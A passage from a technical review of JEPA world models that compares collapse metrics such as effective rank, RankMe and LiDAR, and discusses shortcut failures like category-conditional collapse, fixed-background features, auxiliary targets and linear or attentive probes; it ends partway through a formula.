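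Papers also disagree about what to put into the formula. De Melo Costa and colleagues used singular values, while Dinh and Vo used the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values once the average has been subtracted. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, used a related count, the participation ratio:

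$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are those eigenvalues. The choice can change the answer enormously. Imagine embeddings of 192 numbers in which two directions record the position of the TwoRoom agent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 190 hold random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise makes up 19% of the total variance. The effective rank is about 137 from singular values and 7.8 from eigenvalues, and the participation ratio is 3.1. Without the noise, all three would be 2.

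### RankMe

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using effective rank to choose between training runs when no labels are available. The developer trains several models with different settings, computes the effective rank of each one's embeddings, and keeps the model with the highest rank. If several settings tie, the developer takes the first that reaches the maximum.

The argument for this concerns linear probes. A linear probe multiplies the embeddings by a matrix, which can't create new directions. Let $Y$ be the matrix of correct answers and $P$ the probe's output. If $P$ has rank $R$, then

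$$\|Y-P\|_F^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{r>R}\sigma_r^2(Y).$$

Having too few directions therefore makes some error unavoidable. The inequality doesn't show that adding more will help, and Garrido and colleagues call high rank only a necessary condition.

Garrido and colleagues tested the rule of choosing the model with the highest RankMe score on 110 image models from five methods and on 11 datasets. These models learn to give matching embeddings to two altered versions of one photograph, so they are closely related to JEPAs. Choosing by RankMe instead of by labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, though the loss could be larger for individual choices. When they varied one setting of SimCLR, the model with the highest rank scored 67.1% on ImageNet, against 68.5% for the model chosen using labels. On a test of counting objects, the same two models scored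 48.0% and 51.9%. Garrido and colleagues warn against comparing ranks across different training methods.

### LiDAR

A year later, *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) objected that high rank is too easy to obtain. Multiplying the embeddings by a suitable matrix can change their singular values almost arbitrarily, and even a random mapping may have a high effective rank. The penalties that many training methods use to prevent collapse also raise the rank directly. In I-JEPA, the standard image JEPA, the rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

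LiDAR, short for linear discriminant analysis rank, counts only the directions that separate one underlying item from another:

1. Take $n$ unlabelled images and make $q$ altered or masked versions of each. For I-JEPA, 1,000 images and 50 versions were enough.
2. Average the embeddings of each image's versions. The covariance of these averages, $\Sigma_b$, describes how the images differ from one another.
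3. Measure how the versions of each image scatter around their own average. This gives $\Sigma_w$, to which the method adds a small constant so that it can be inverted.
4. Compute the effective rank from the eigenvalues of

$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

For example, an embedding could have two uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 9 between images and 1 within them, and the other with a variance of 0.1 between images and 9 within them. The total variances are 10 and 9.1, so plain effective rank is almost 2. LiDAR uses the ratio of between-image to within-image variance, which is 9 for the first direction and 0.011 for the second, and gives 1.01.

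Thilak and colleagues then checked how closely each measure's ranking of models matched their ranking by linear probe accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. "Altered images" means plain effective rank computed on images altered in the same way as the training images.

| Models compared | RankMe | RankMe, altered images | LiDAR |
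|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied systematically | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, settings drawn at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec (a related masking method) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, end of training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR was clearly better in most rows, but part of its advantage on I-JEPA came from using altered images. Even a measure that ordered the models well could lead to a poor choice. Among the 20 I-JEPA models with random settings, the best had an accuracy of 69.0%. Choosing by either version of plain rank gave a model with 53.4% accuracy, despite their high correlations. Choosing by LiDAR gave 61.2% when it was computed on the encoder and 66.9% when it was computed on the target encoder.

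Thilak and colleagues report that LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy, notably for VICReg models with long embeddings. The method also depends on what the developer counts as one item, which is simple to decide for photographs but much harder for a world model. If the developer treats the frames of one PushT clip as versions of a single item, the block's movement goes into $\Sigma_w$, and LiDAR discounts the information a planner most needs. LiDAR would also give full credit for encoding a watermark that differs from photograph to photograph and survives the alterations.

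### Wider tests, and the decay of the spectrum

The original tests compared fairly similar models. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 vision models on six image-classification datasets. Across all the models, RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy was only weak to moderate, from 0.09 to 0.46.

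Within one architecture, RankMe did far better, with significant correlations in 23 of 24 comparisons. But when the researchers divided each rank by the embedding's number of dimensions, nearly all of those correlations vanished or reversed. For the RegNet family of networks, the correlation on the CIFAR-100 dataset went from 0.90 to −0.54. Larger models often have embeddings with more dimensions, so model size may explain much of RankMe's success.

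RankMe did less well on self-supervised models, the group that includes JEPAs. Across 32 of them, it correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of the six datasets. This doesn't exactly repeat the original test, because Arputharaj and colleagues measured rank at the encoder's output, while Garrido and colleagues measured it after the projector, an extra network that developers attach during training and then discard.

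A different measure, intrinsic dimension, did best overall. It estimates how many numbers are needed to locate an embedding among its neighbours, using the distances to the two nearest ones. Lower values went with higher accuracy for self-supervised models on five datasets, with correlations from −0.46 to −0.88, but not on satellite images. Embeddings can have low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank at the same time. For example, one number is enough to locate a point along a wire, even if the wire bends through all three dimensions of a room.

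Other measures look at how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. The best known, α-ReQ, fits a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where a large $\alpha$ means that a few directions dominate. Its proposers argued in 2022 that the best embeddings have an $\alpha$ near 1. Later tests give little support for this. When Garrido and colleagues used α-ReQ to choose VICReg's learning rate, they got a model with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for RankMe's choice. Arputharaj and colleagues found that the estimate depends heavily on which part of the spectrum the developer fits. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy on three datasets tended to fall as $\alpha$ approached the supposed ideal. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), which compares layers within language models, found that how closely the spectrum follows a power law was a better guide to a layer's quality than $\alpha$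 itself.

### Which layer, which inputs, which network

Different representations within one model can have very different effective ranks. *GOLeWM* describes a relative of LeWM that represents a PushT frame as several separate lists of numbers, called slots, and combines them into one global embedding. Over three training runs, the effective rank was about 82 for the global embedding and between 9.5 and 11.5 for the slots joined together, although the joined slots have more dimensions. The global embedding is computed from the slots, so it can't contain any information they lack. Its higher rank probably comes from SIGReg, the Gaussian regulariser, which acts on the global embedding alone. In one of the models, the slots for the pusher and the block held 95.9% of the slots' variance, so the slots' lower rank may reflect a sensible concentration on the two objects that matter.

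Measuring the encoder also leaves the predictor unchecked. Since the ideal prediction is the average target for a given context $c$, the covariance of the targets splits into

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid c]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z\mid c)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the covariance of the predictions, so ideal predictions never vary more than their targets in any direction, and they may vary much less even when the encoder has not collapsed. A high rank among predictions can also mislead. I-JEPA's predictor receives the location of the patch it must fill in, so its outputs can differ because the locations differ. For a planner, a more useful check is to hold the current frame fixed and vary the action. If the predicted embeddings barely change, the planner can't use them to choose an action, however high the encoder's rank is.

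Effective rank depends on the inputs as well as the layer. It cannot exceed the number of inputs, so a hundred frames can show at most a hundred directions. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave over 95% of the final value for embeddings of 2,048 numbers, and they used 25,600 images. *NeuroLens* (2026), which compares brain recordings from different days, uses the same number of trials for each day so that sample size can't cause differences between days. The content of the inputs also matters. When Garrido and colleagues moved from ImageNet to other image collections, the effective rank of the same models dropped by around half, although the order of the models hardly changed.

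Training data can hide a collapse altogether. While the held-out rank of Dinh and Vo's text model collapsed, its rank on training sentences rose to about 500. Ren and colleagues explain how a related failure can arise in models of video or other sequences. In a short recording, the noise in one frame may resemble the noise in the next by pure chance. The size of this resemblance is roughly

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{d/T},$$

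where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $d$ the number of measurements per frame and $T$ the number of frames. If it exceeds the real regularities, a model trained with a stop-gradient can encode the noise, and a variance penalty will stretch that noise until its spread looks healthy. Ren and colleagues call this signal collapse. They show that statistics from the training data can't detect it, while a probe tested on held-out data can. In their simulation of a point moving around a circle, seen through 32 noisy measurements, the stop-gradient model recovered the point's position worst when recordings were short and the point moved fast.

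### What a low or a high value permits an overseer to infer

A value near 1 on varied, held-out inputs is strong evidence of collapse at that layer. A value that is low but not near 1 is harder to interpret, because some tasks have few relevant variables. For example, two numbers are enough to describe the state of TwoRoom, and five for PushT.

Some evidence suggests that a lower rank can even improve planning. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) describes a variant of LeWM that applies the Gaussian penalty only within smaller subspaces. The variant had a lower effective rank than LeWM and planned better in all four test environments, with the largest gains on TwoRoom and Cube, where the rank fell most. Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and the new penalty may have helped for some other reason. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) also reports better planning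 when variance is uneven across directions, with effective ranks between 74 and 111 out of 192. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes TwoRoom checkpoints in which rank rose from 18.6 to 67.8 while latent distance became a worse guide for planning. These results don't make low rank a goal, because an encoder may reasonably spread five variables over more than five directions, as in the bent wire example.

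A high effective rank rules out collapse into a few directions for that layer and sample, but it doesn't show what the directions represent. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, uses the same formula and treats a higher value as a sign of noisy features. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that strong weight decay could raise the rank of a model's output matrix while making the model worse, and treats high rank as a by-product of good training settings.

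Results from JEPAs are similar. In the ImageNet trials by De Melo Costa and colleagues, adding SIGReg raised the effective rank from 107 to 186, and initializing the predictor so that it nearly copied its input raised it to 189. Those two ranks are almost equal, but the model with a rank of 189 was 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

*UWM-JEPA* (2026) therefore counts a model as failing if its effective rank is below 2 or if a linear probe explains less than 5% of the variation in held-out data. One of the comparison models failed mainly on rank. Another had a probe score near zero, but its rank was high enough to pass a check of rank alone. Effective rank also describes only the embeddings, so, as *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, it can't show whether the target the model learned to predict reduces to something simpler.

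## Can a model avoid collapse and still learn the wrong thing?

Yes, because collapse measures count how many ways the embeddings vary, and embeddings can vary for reasons that nobody cares about. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (Gollam Rabby and Sören Auer, August 2026) describes a model that distinguished a paper's claims from its methods, but whose predictions could not be used to tell one paper from another. The paper calls this category-conditional collapse, meaning that embeddings differ between categories but hardly at all within one.

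### A model that learned the category and not the article

Rabby and Auer trained a Graph-JEPA, a version of the architecture made for graphs, on data from 57,903 scientific articles. An automated process had split each article into short texts labelled as claims, method, result, evidence and implications. A frozen sentence encoder turned each text into an embedding, and links joined the texts of each article into a small graph. Each training example hid one aspect of an article (its claims, method or result), and the predictor had to supply the missing embedding from the rest of the article and a cue identifying the hidden aspect.

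The usual checks looked good. A linear probe identified the article's field from 488 possibilities with an accuracy of 0.871. Always guessing the most common field would have scored below 0.05. The effective rank of the embeddings was between 18 and 47, out of a possible 128.

Rabby and Auer then tested whether a prediction pointed to the right article. For each of 4,000 articles, the model predicted the embedding of the hidden aspect, and they ranked every candidate of that type in the collection by its similarity to the prediction. With $N$ candidates and the correct one in position $r$, the score in bits is

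$$\mathcal{B} = \tfrac{1}{N}\log_2 N! \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\log_2 r].$$

The first term is the average of $\log_2 r$ under random ordering, so guessing scores zero. Each extra bit halves the geometric mean position of the correct answer, which is about 21,300 under random ordering. A perfect model always ranks the correct answer first and scores 14.379 bits. The Graph-JEPA scored 0.00 bits, the same as guessing.

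An impossible task or a bug in the scoring code could also have produced the score of zero, so Rabby and Auer ran three controls on a nearly identical set of 58,145 articles. A perfect score on this set is 14.385 bits.

| Method | Needs training? | Bits recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average the embeddings of the article's visible texts | No | 14.281 |
| BM25, a standard keyword search on the raw text | No | 14.335 |
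| A simpler predictor working from the frozen text embeddings | Yes | 14.220 |
| Graph-JEPA | Yes | 0.00 |

Keyword search still recovered 14.250 bits after the researchers deleted every five-word phrase that the query shared with the correct answer, so the information was available and the test could detect it. The simpler predictor trained successfully under the same masking and scoring, but it differs from the Graph-JEPA in both its inputs and its design, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the Graph-JEPA's failure.

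### Where the variance was

In the frozen text embeddings, the identity of the article accounted for 86.05% of the variance and the type of aspect for 0.40%. In the trained embeddings, the article accounted for 0.39% and the aspect for 99.61%.

These figures compare the model's inputs with its final state, and the input figures come from a different sentence encoder, so they can't show whether training erased the differences between articles. The effective rank of the pooled embeddings (one per aspect of each article) was already at its final value before training began. The articles may therefore have been nearly indistinguishable in the untrained network, and training may not have pushed it to change. Rabby and Auer describe both possibilities and planned to decide between them by measuring the variance at every checkpoint, but their table gives only the last one.

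Every article has claims, a method and a result, so an embedding that recorded only the aspect could not reveal the article's field. Since the probe succeeded, the encoder must have kept some information about the article in the small remainder of the variance, where a linear probe can pick up a small difference by giving it a large weight. A simulation by Rabby and Auer supports this explanation. With 20,000 candidates, giving 99.61% of the variance to the category removed 11.0 of the 12.8 available bits. They could not explain the rest of the failure.

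The fault was visible in the predictions, whose effective rank across the 4,000 queries was 1.9. This fits the diagnosis, because a predictor that only distinguishes three categories can't produce a rank above 3.

The rank of 18 looked reassuring partly because of how the researchers computed it. They averaged the ranks of three categories, about 5 for claims, 47 for methods and 2 for results. A rank computed within one category leaves out the differences between categories, which accounted for nearly all the variance here. When the three categories are pooled, Rabby and Auer report a rank of 1.97, low enough to indicate a problem. The pooled rank also has limits as a check. Two variants with extra variance penalties had pooled ranks of 12.1 and 13.9, and Rabby and Auer report that neither could retrieve articles, although they omit the scores because those runs used an older test.

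### Why keeping only the category is optimal

Suppose the target encoder gives every claim the embedding (1, 0), every method (0, 1) and every result (−1, −1), whichever article the text comes from. When the cue indicates that the method is missing, the predictor outputs (0, 1), which is exactly right for every article in the collection.

In general, let $a(t)$ be the category of the hidden text $t$, and let $\gamma$ assign one fixed embedding to each category. If the target encoder computes $g(t)=\gamma(a(t))$ and the predictor uses the cue in the context $c$ to compute $f(c)=\gamma(a(t))$, then

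$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(c)-g(t)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\gamma(a(t))-\gamma(a(t))\|^2 = 0 .$$

A squared error can't be negative, so this solution's loss of zero is a global optimum that neither longer training nor a better optimiser could improve on. An encoder that gave each article's method its own embedding could also reach zero, as long as the visible texts identify the article. That encoder would hold all the information that retrieval needs, while the category-only encoder holds none of it, yet their losses are the same. The category-only encoder also passes any test for constant embeddings, because its three points differ.

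Predicting the category's average gives a low error only because the target encoder can drop the same differences that the predictor ignores, which is also how Dinh and Vo explain their text model's collapse. If the targets were the frozen text embeddings, predicting the average would leave a large error.

This explains why one attempted fix failed. Rabby and Auer rescaled the inputs so that every direction had equal variance. The article's share of the variance in the trained embeddings rose from 0.39% to 9.86%, but retrieval stayed at zero. The category was still easy to read from the inputs, so the shortcut was still available. The proof shows that a model using the shortcut can't lower its loss by abandoning it, but not that training will prefer the shortcut.

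### The repair, and what the repaired score measures

Rabby and Auer repaired the model by switching to a contrastive loss, which rewards a prediction for being closer to its own target than to the other targets in the batch, and by subtracting each category's average from the targets. Retrieval rose to 14.377 of 14.379 bits. In a shorter pair of runs, they changed only the loss, and retrieval fell from 14.359 bits with the contrastive loss to 0.307 with regression. The regression run recovered only 2% of the information, even though its training loss ended at about $10^{-25}$, which is effectively zero.

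That comparison is strong evidence that the loss matters. There is weaker evidence for the study's explanation of the fix, which is that subtracting the averages made the category useless as an answer. In the same later series of runs, the contrastive loss reached 14.289 bits without the subtraction, although a contrastive loss had recovered nothing in the earlier series. Something else must have changed between the two series, and the study doesn't isolate it.

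The near-perfect score is also weak evidence of reasoning, the ability that training on the graph of claims, methods and results was supposed to develop. The graph links method to result in every article, 57,903 links in all. Because this link is always present, it carries no information about any particular article, and the same is true of the other links among an article's claims, method and result. A network that passes information along these links can only mix the article's own texts together. The untrained average already does that, and it scored 13.865 bits, 96.4% of the maximum, with the sentence encoder used for the Graph-JEPA. A high score therefore shows that the model can match texts from the same article, which is possible from shared vocabulary alone.

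Rabby and Auer compared retrieval with a separate probe meant to test reasoning. Across ten repaired configurations, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.24, too weak to mean anything with so few runs, and the configuration with the worst retrieval had the best probe score. They warn that the probe's data may be bad. They also tried to build a harder target from evidence that contradicts a claim, but 26% of the links to such evidence led to duplicated placeholder text, including one string that appeared 3,031 times. A model could therefore have scored well on that target by recognising the placeholder text.

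The experimental results all come from one collection of articles. Rabby and Auer's version of Graph-JEPA also scored only 0.686 on a standard benchmark where the original method's developers reported 0.874, so the results may reflect Rabby and Auer's pipeline more than Graph-JEPAs in general. The proof doesn't depend on the articles or the pipeline.

### The background that never changes

A cue that identifies the category is an unusually convenient shortcut. Video has another shortcut even without such a cue, because some things stay the same for the whole clip.

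Sobal and colleagues tested this in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), using videos of a dot moving on a square. Each video had 17 frames, and the model received the dot's displacement between frames as the action. They placed either random noise or a photograph behind the dot. In some videos this background changed at every frame, while in others it stayed fixed but differed between videos. They trained JEPAs on a million sequences, using either VICReg or the contrastive method SimCLR to prevent collapse, and then trained a linear probe to find the dot.

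The JEPAs located the dot well without special tuning when the background changed at every frame, while a model that reconstructed pixels did much worse unless it was retuned. With a fixed background, the JEPAs failed even when tuned for each noise level, but the reconstruction model kept working until the background was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Adding a second dot that never moved harmed the JEPAs in a similar way.

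The explanation resembles the one for the three categories. Let the encoder copy some of the background's noise values into its embedding, $g(o_t)=s$, and let the predictor return whatever it receives, $f(s,a)=s$. The background is the same in the next frame, so

$$f\big(g(o_t),a_t\big)-g(o_{t+1}) = s-s = 0 .$$

Different videos have different backgrounds, so the embeddings vary across the batch and satisfy VICReg's variance penalty. The noise values are independent, so the covariance penalty is zero too. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the embedding contains no information about the dot. Balestriero and LeCun compare designing earlier safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole, partly because degenerate embeddings can satisfy those safeguards. Independent Gaussian values with equal variance would also satisfy their own safeguard, SIGReg.

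*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found the same failure in two contrastive predictive models, on both simulated and experimental data. The paper explains that the objective needs variety and predictability, and a persistent background provides both because it differs between recordings but stays the same within each one. The dot's position is also predictable given the actions, but it is only two numbers, while a noisy background can fill a whole embedding with independent values.

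*H-JEPA* (2026) fairly objects that the zero-loss argument shows only that the bad encoder reaches the minimum, not that training prefers it. The argument also covers only Gaussian noise and a predictor that copies its input. The paper strengthens the argument on all three points and uses the results to argue for an extra training term, an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires the model to infer the action from the embeddings before and after it. The model can't do this if the embedding stays constant throughout a video.

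Sobal and colleagues had already trained an encoder this way, and it found the dot with every kind of background. But such an encoder learns only what the actions affect, and in further experiments with three dots, it missed useful information about the rest of the scene. *H-JEPA* also describes a problem that its own arguments don't resolve. A distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, is as easy to forecast as a fixed background.

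Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dash-cam video might likewise encode the clouds instead of the traffic, but this is a guess based on a toy experiment. They also propose giving the model the differences between frames, which would remove a fixed background, including any part of it that matters.

### When a preference for the predictable helps

The preference that ruins the fixed-background test has a useful side. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out the mathematics at Apple for simplified networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. Each feature of the data has a value $x$ in the context and $y$ in the target, and two numbers describe it:

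$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}[xy], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} .$$

The covariance $\lambda$ is large when the feature has large values that vary together in the context and the target. The regression coefficient $\rho$ measures how much of the feature's value in the context carries over to the target. A feature with large but noisy values can have a high $\lambda$ and a low $\rho$.

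Let $w$ be the strength of the encoder's response to the feature and $L$ the number of layers in the encoder. Littwin and colleagues show that during training

$$\dot w_{\text{JEPA}} = \lambda w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3, \qquad \dot w_{\text{rec}} = \lambda w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3 ,$$

where "rec" stands for a model that reconstructs the data. The equations differ in a single exponent. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at

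$$w_{\text{JEPA}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad w_{\text{rec}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)} .$$

Suppose the encoder has five layers and the data has a clean feature with $\rho=0.9$ and a noisy one with $\rho=0.5$. The JEPA's final responses are 0.59 to the clean feature and 0.03 to the noisy one, a ratio of about 19. The reconstruction model's are 0.92 and 0.56, a ratio of only 1.6. With a single layer, the JEPA's responses would be 0.9 and 0.5, so most of the effect comes from depth.

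Reconstruction models and JEPAs can also learn features in different orders. Littwin and colleagues simulated data in which the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients. The reconstruction model learned the high-covariance features first, and the JEPA learned the features in the opposite order. If training stops early, the two models may have learned almost entirely different features.

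The same quantity could explain both halves of the moving-dot experiment. If one frame is the context and the next is the target, noise that changes completely between frames has $\rho=0$, so a JEPA should suppress it. A background that never changes has $\rho=1$, the highest value possible for a feature with a steady spread, so a JEPA should favour it. This explanation goes beyond what Littwin and colleagues proved. They studied linear networks that start from specially arranged weights and receive no actions, assumed that features are independent, and prevented collapse with a stop-gradient instead of VICReg or SimCLR.

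Whether the bias helps therefore depends on how the embedding is used. A model that favours persistent features and ignores flickering light is useful for telling whether a video shows a kitchen or a garage. But a planner working in that kitchen needs the position of a cup that sits still for most of the recording and then moves suddenly.

### An unrecorded ball under SIGReg

An encoder can also fail to represent a moving object that the planner has to control, even without a distracting background. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWM with SIGReg on scenes with two balls. A white ball moved on its own, bouncing off the walls, and a red ball moved only in response to actions. The planner had to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

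Zhu and colleagues took pairs of frames and compared the distance between their embeddings with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the planner was supposed to move. The embeddings were well spread out, so the model had not collapsed, but the distances between them did not track the red ball's movement. They call this physical representation laziness. Replacing SIGReg with a newer regulariser, VISReg, did not prevent it.

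They then repeated the test with more white balls and compared LeWM with a version also trained to report the balls' positions. Success meant bringing the red ball to its target in four steps.

| White balls | LeWM: correlation for red ball | LeWM: correlation for white balls | LeWM: success | With position training: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | 0.423 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.417 | 2.7% | 81.2% |
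| 6 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 1.9% | 67.2% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the encoder keeps only the minimum needed to reduce the prediction loss. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the encoder neglected the red ball in particular, since the predictor receives the actions that move that ball and its motion should be easy to forecast. With six white balls, the distances tracked neither colour.

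A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that the position is missing from the embedding, which could record it too faintly to affect the distance. In the same study, LeWM's correlations were 0.010 on Reacher and 0.020 on Cube, yet it succeeded in 84.8% and 66.4% of attempts. For the two-ball task, it makes little practical difference whether the position is missing or just faint, because the planner uses the same distance and fails.

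The position training adds an auxiliary head, a small network trained to compute the objects' positions and sizes from the embedding. The head's errors also adjust the encoder, which trains the encoder to make that information available. The developers remove the head after training. Because the white balls look identical, the head predicts sums of sines and cosines of their coordinates, which don't depend on how the balls are numbered. With one white ball, the correlation for the red ball rose to 0.431, while the correlation for the white ball fell from 0.423 to 0.325.

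The gains on the standard tasks were small, from 91.2% to 95.2% on PushT and from 84.0% to 86.0% on TwoRoom. The repair also needs labels. Zhu and colleagues took exact positions from the simulator and had to decide beforehand which objects mattered. They suggest object detectors could supply the labels for real video but did not test this.

### What an added target forces the model to keep

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove which distinctions such an addition protects. Their model has an encoder $E$, a predictor $T$ that takes actions into account, and an auxiliary head $P$ that must compute some chosen function $p$ of the observation, such as a reward. Let $f(o,a)$ be the observation that follows $o$ after action $a$. The theorem assumes that training has succeeded completely:

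$$T(E(o),a)=E(f(o,a)) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E(o))=p(o) \quad \text{for every } o \text{ and } a .$$

Then two observations must have different embeddings if their values of $p$ differ now, or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

To prove this, suppose two such observations had the same embedding. The predictor would then give the same embedding for both after any sequence of actions, so the auxiliary head would output the same value for both after the sequence that separates them. But the true values differ after that sequence, and the head's output is always correct, so the two observations must have different embeddings.

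Even a very simple auxiliary target can therefore make a model keep a lot of information. Yu and colleagues trained a model on pictures containing zero to eight objects, with actions that add or remove one. The reward was 1 for exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. Pictures with two and three objects both have a reward of 0, but they need different embeddings because adding one object changes the reward only for the picture with three. The same reasoning separates all nine counts, and the trained embeddings formed nine clusters. A decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from the embeddings.

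Neither loss did this alone. Training the encoder only on the reward gave three rough groups, and training it only on prediction gave complete collapse. The choice of auxiliary target determined what the model kept. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with a random function of the whole image, the embeddings kept the positions and some of the shapes and colours, but no longer grouped the pictures by count.

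In PushT, a reward for reaching the goal pose would keep the block's angle in the embedding, because the same pushes can bring the block to the goal from one starting angle but not from another. The embedding could still lose the floor's colour, which never affects the reward.

The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the world is deterministic and that both losses are exactly zero. The counting experiment does not strictly meet the first, because the objects jump to random positions after every action. A version of the theorem for finite data covers only the differences that the data reveal, so the recordings must include the same action taken from both of the observations being distinguished. The theorem also guarantees only that the model won't merge observations that differ in the relevant way, so the model may still separate observations that don't. Yu and colleagues sometimes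 saw the nine clusters spread into large blobs during training, and they plotted the moments when the clusters were tightest.

The theorem also does not cover distances between embeddings. In the two-ball task, a perfect auxiliary head could recover the red ball's position even if it had only a tiny effect on the embedding, but a planner that compares distances could not use such a weak signal.

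## What do probes reveal about what the model has encoded?

Collapse measures count the directions in which embeddings vary. A probe, a small model trained on frozen embeddings, tests whether they vary with a particular property, such as the angle of the block in PushT. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. Much of the later debate about what a good probe score means was among researchers studying language models.

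### Linear and attentive probes

To train a linear probe for PushT, a developer runs recorded frames through the encoder and stores each embedding $h$ next to the true value $y$ from the simulator. The probe is

$$\hat y = W h + b ,$$

and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to reduce the squared error on some of the recordings. The developer then measures $R^2$ on the rest. LeWM's embeddings have 192 numbers, so a probe for the block's two coordinates has 386 weights. Angles need a small trick. Because 359° and 1° are neighbours, the probe predicts the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself.

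Consecutive frames look almost the same, so splitting a dataset by individual frames puts near-copies of the training frames into the test set. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) avoids this by assigning whole trajectories to training, validation or testing.

The main reason to use a linear probe is that a linear map can compute very little on its own. The choice also has some theoretical support. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that LeJEPA can linearly recover the variables behind a scene when they are independent and Gaussian. The angle of a block in PushT lies on a circle and is not Gaussian, so the theory only partly covers PushT.

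LeWM produces one embedding per frame, but larger encoders produce one per patch. V-JEPA 2 turns a 64-frame clip into 8,192 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. The simplest probe averages them all. If a cup covers two of the 256 patches in each frame, its patches make up less than 1% of the average, and a linear probe may miss the cup.

An attentive probe learns which patches to read. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) defines it, for each of several attention heads, as

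$$\hat p = \sum_i a_i\, W^v p_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top W^k p_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top W^k p_j)} ,$$

where $p_i$ is the embedding of patch $i$, and training adjusts the query $q$ and the matrices $W^k$ and $W^v$ along with a final linear layer. The weight $a_i$ is large for patches that match the query, so the cup's patches can dominate the result. The original V-JEPA used a larger version, which *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes as equivalent to a full transformer block.

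The pooling step has $2d^2+d$ weights, or about 2.1 million for embeddings of 1,024 numbers. That is far fewer than the encoder has, but many more than the few thousand labelled clips an overseer might have.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A PushT frame's pixels also contain the block's angle, and a large enough network could learn to extract it from them without any encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from an embedding that loses no information. The probe's score may therefore be weak evidence about the encoder.

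Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, which only the probe itself can learn. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

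$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the score on the real tags by only 0.1 points but raised the score on the random tags to 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5. The probe used nearly all of the added capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

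Choosing the probe's size by hand is awkward, and Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort directly. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version of the method:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression.
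2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next, larger block. Labels the probe finds likely cost few bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent and continue to the end.

With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ items in the first block and $S$ blocks in all, the total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(j)} ,$$

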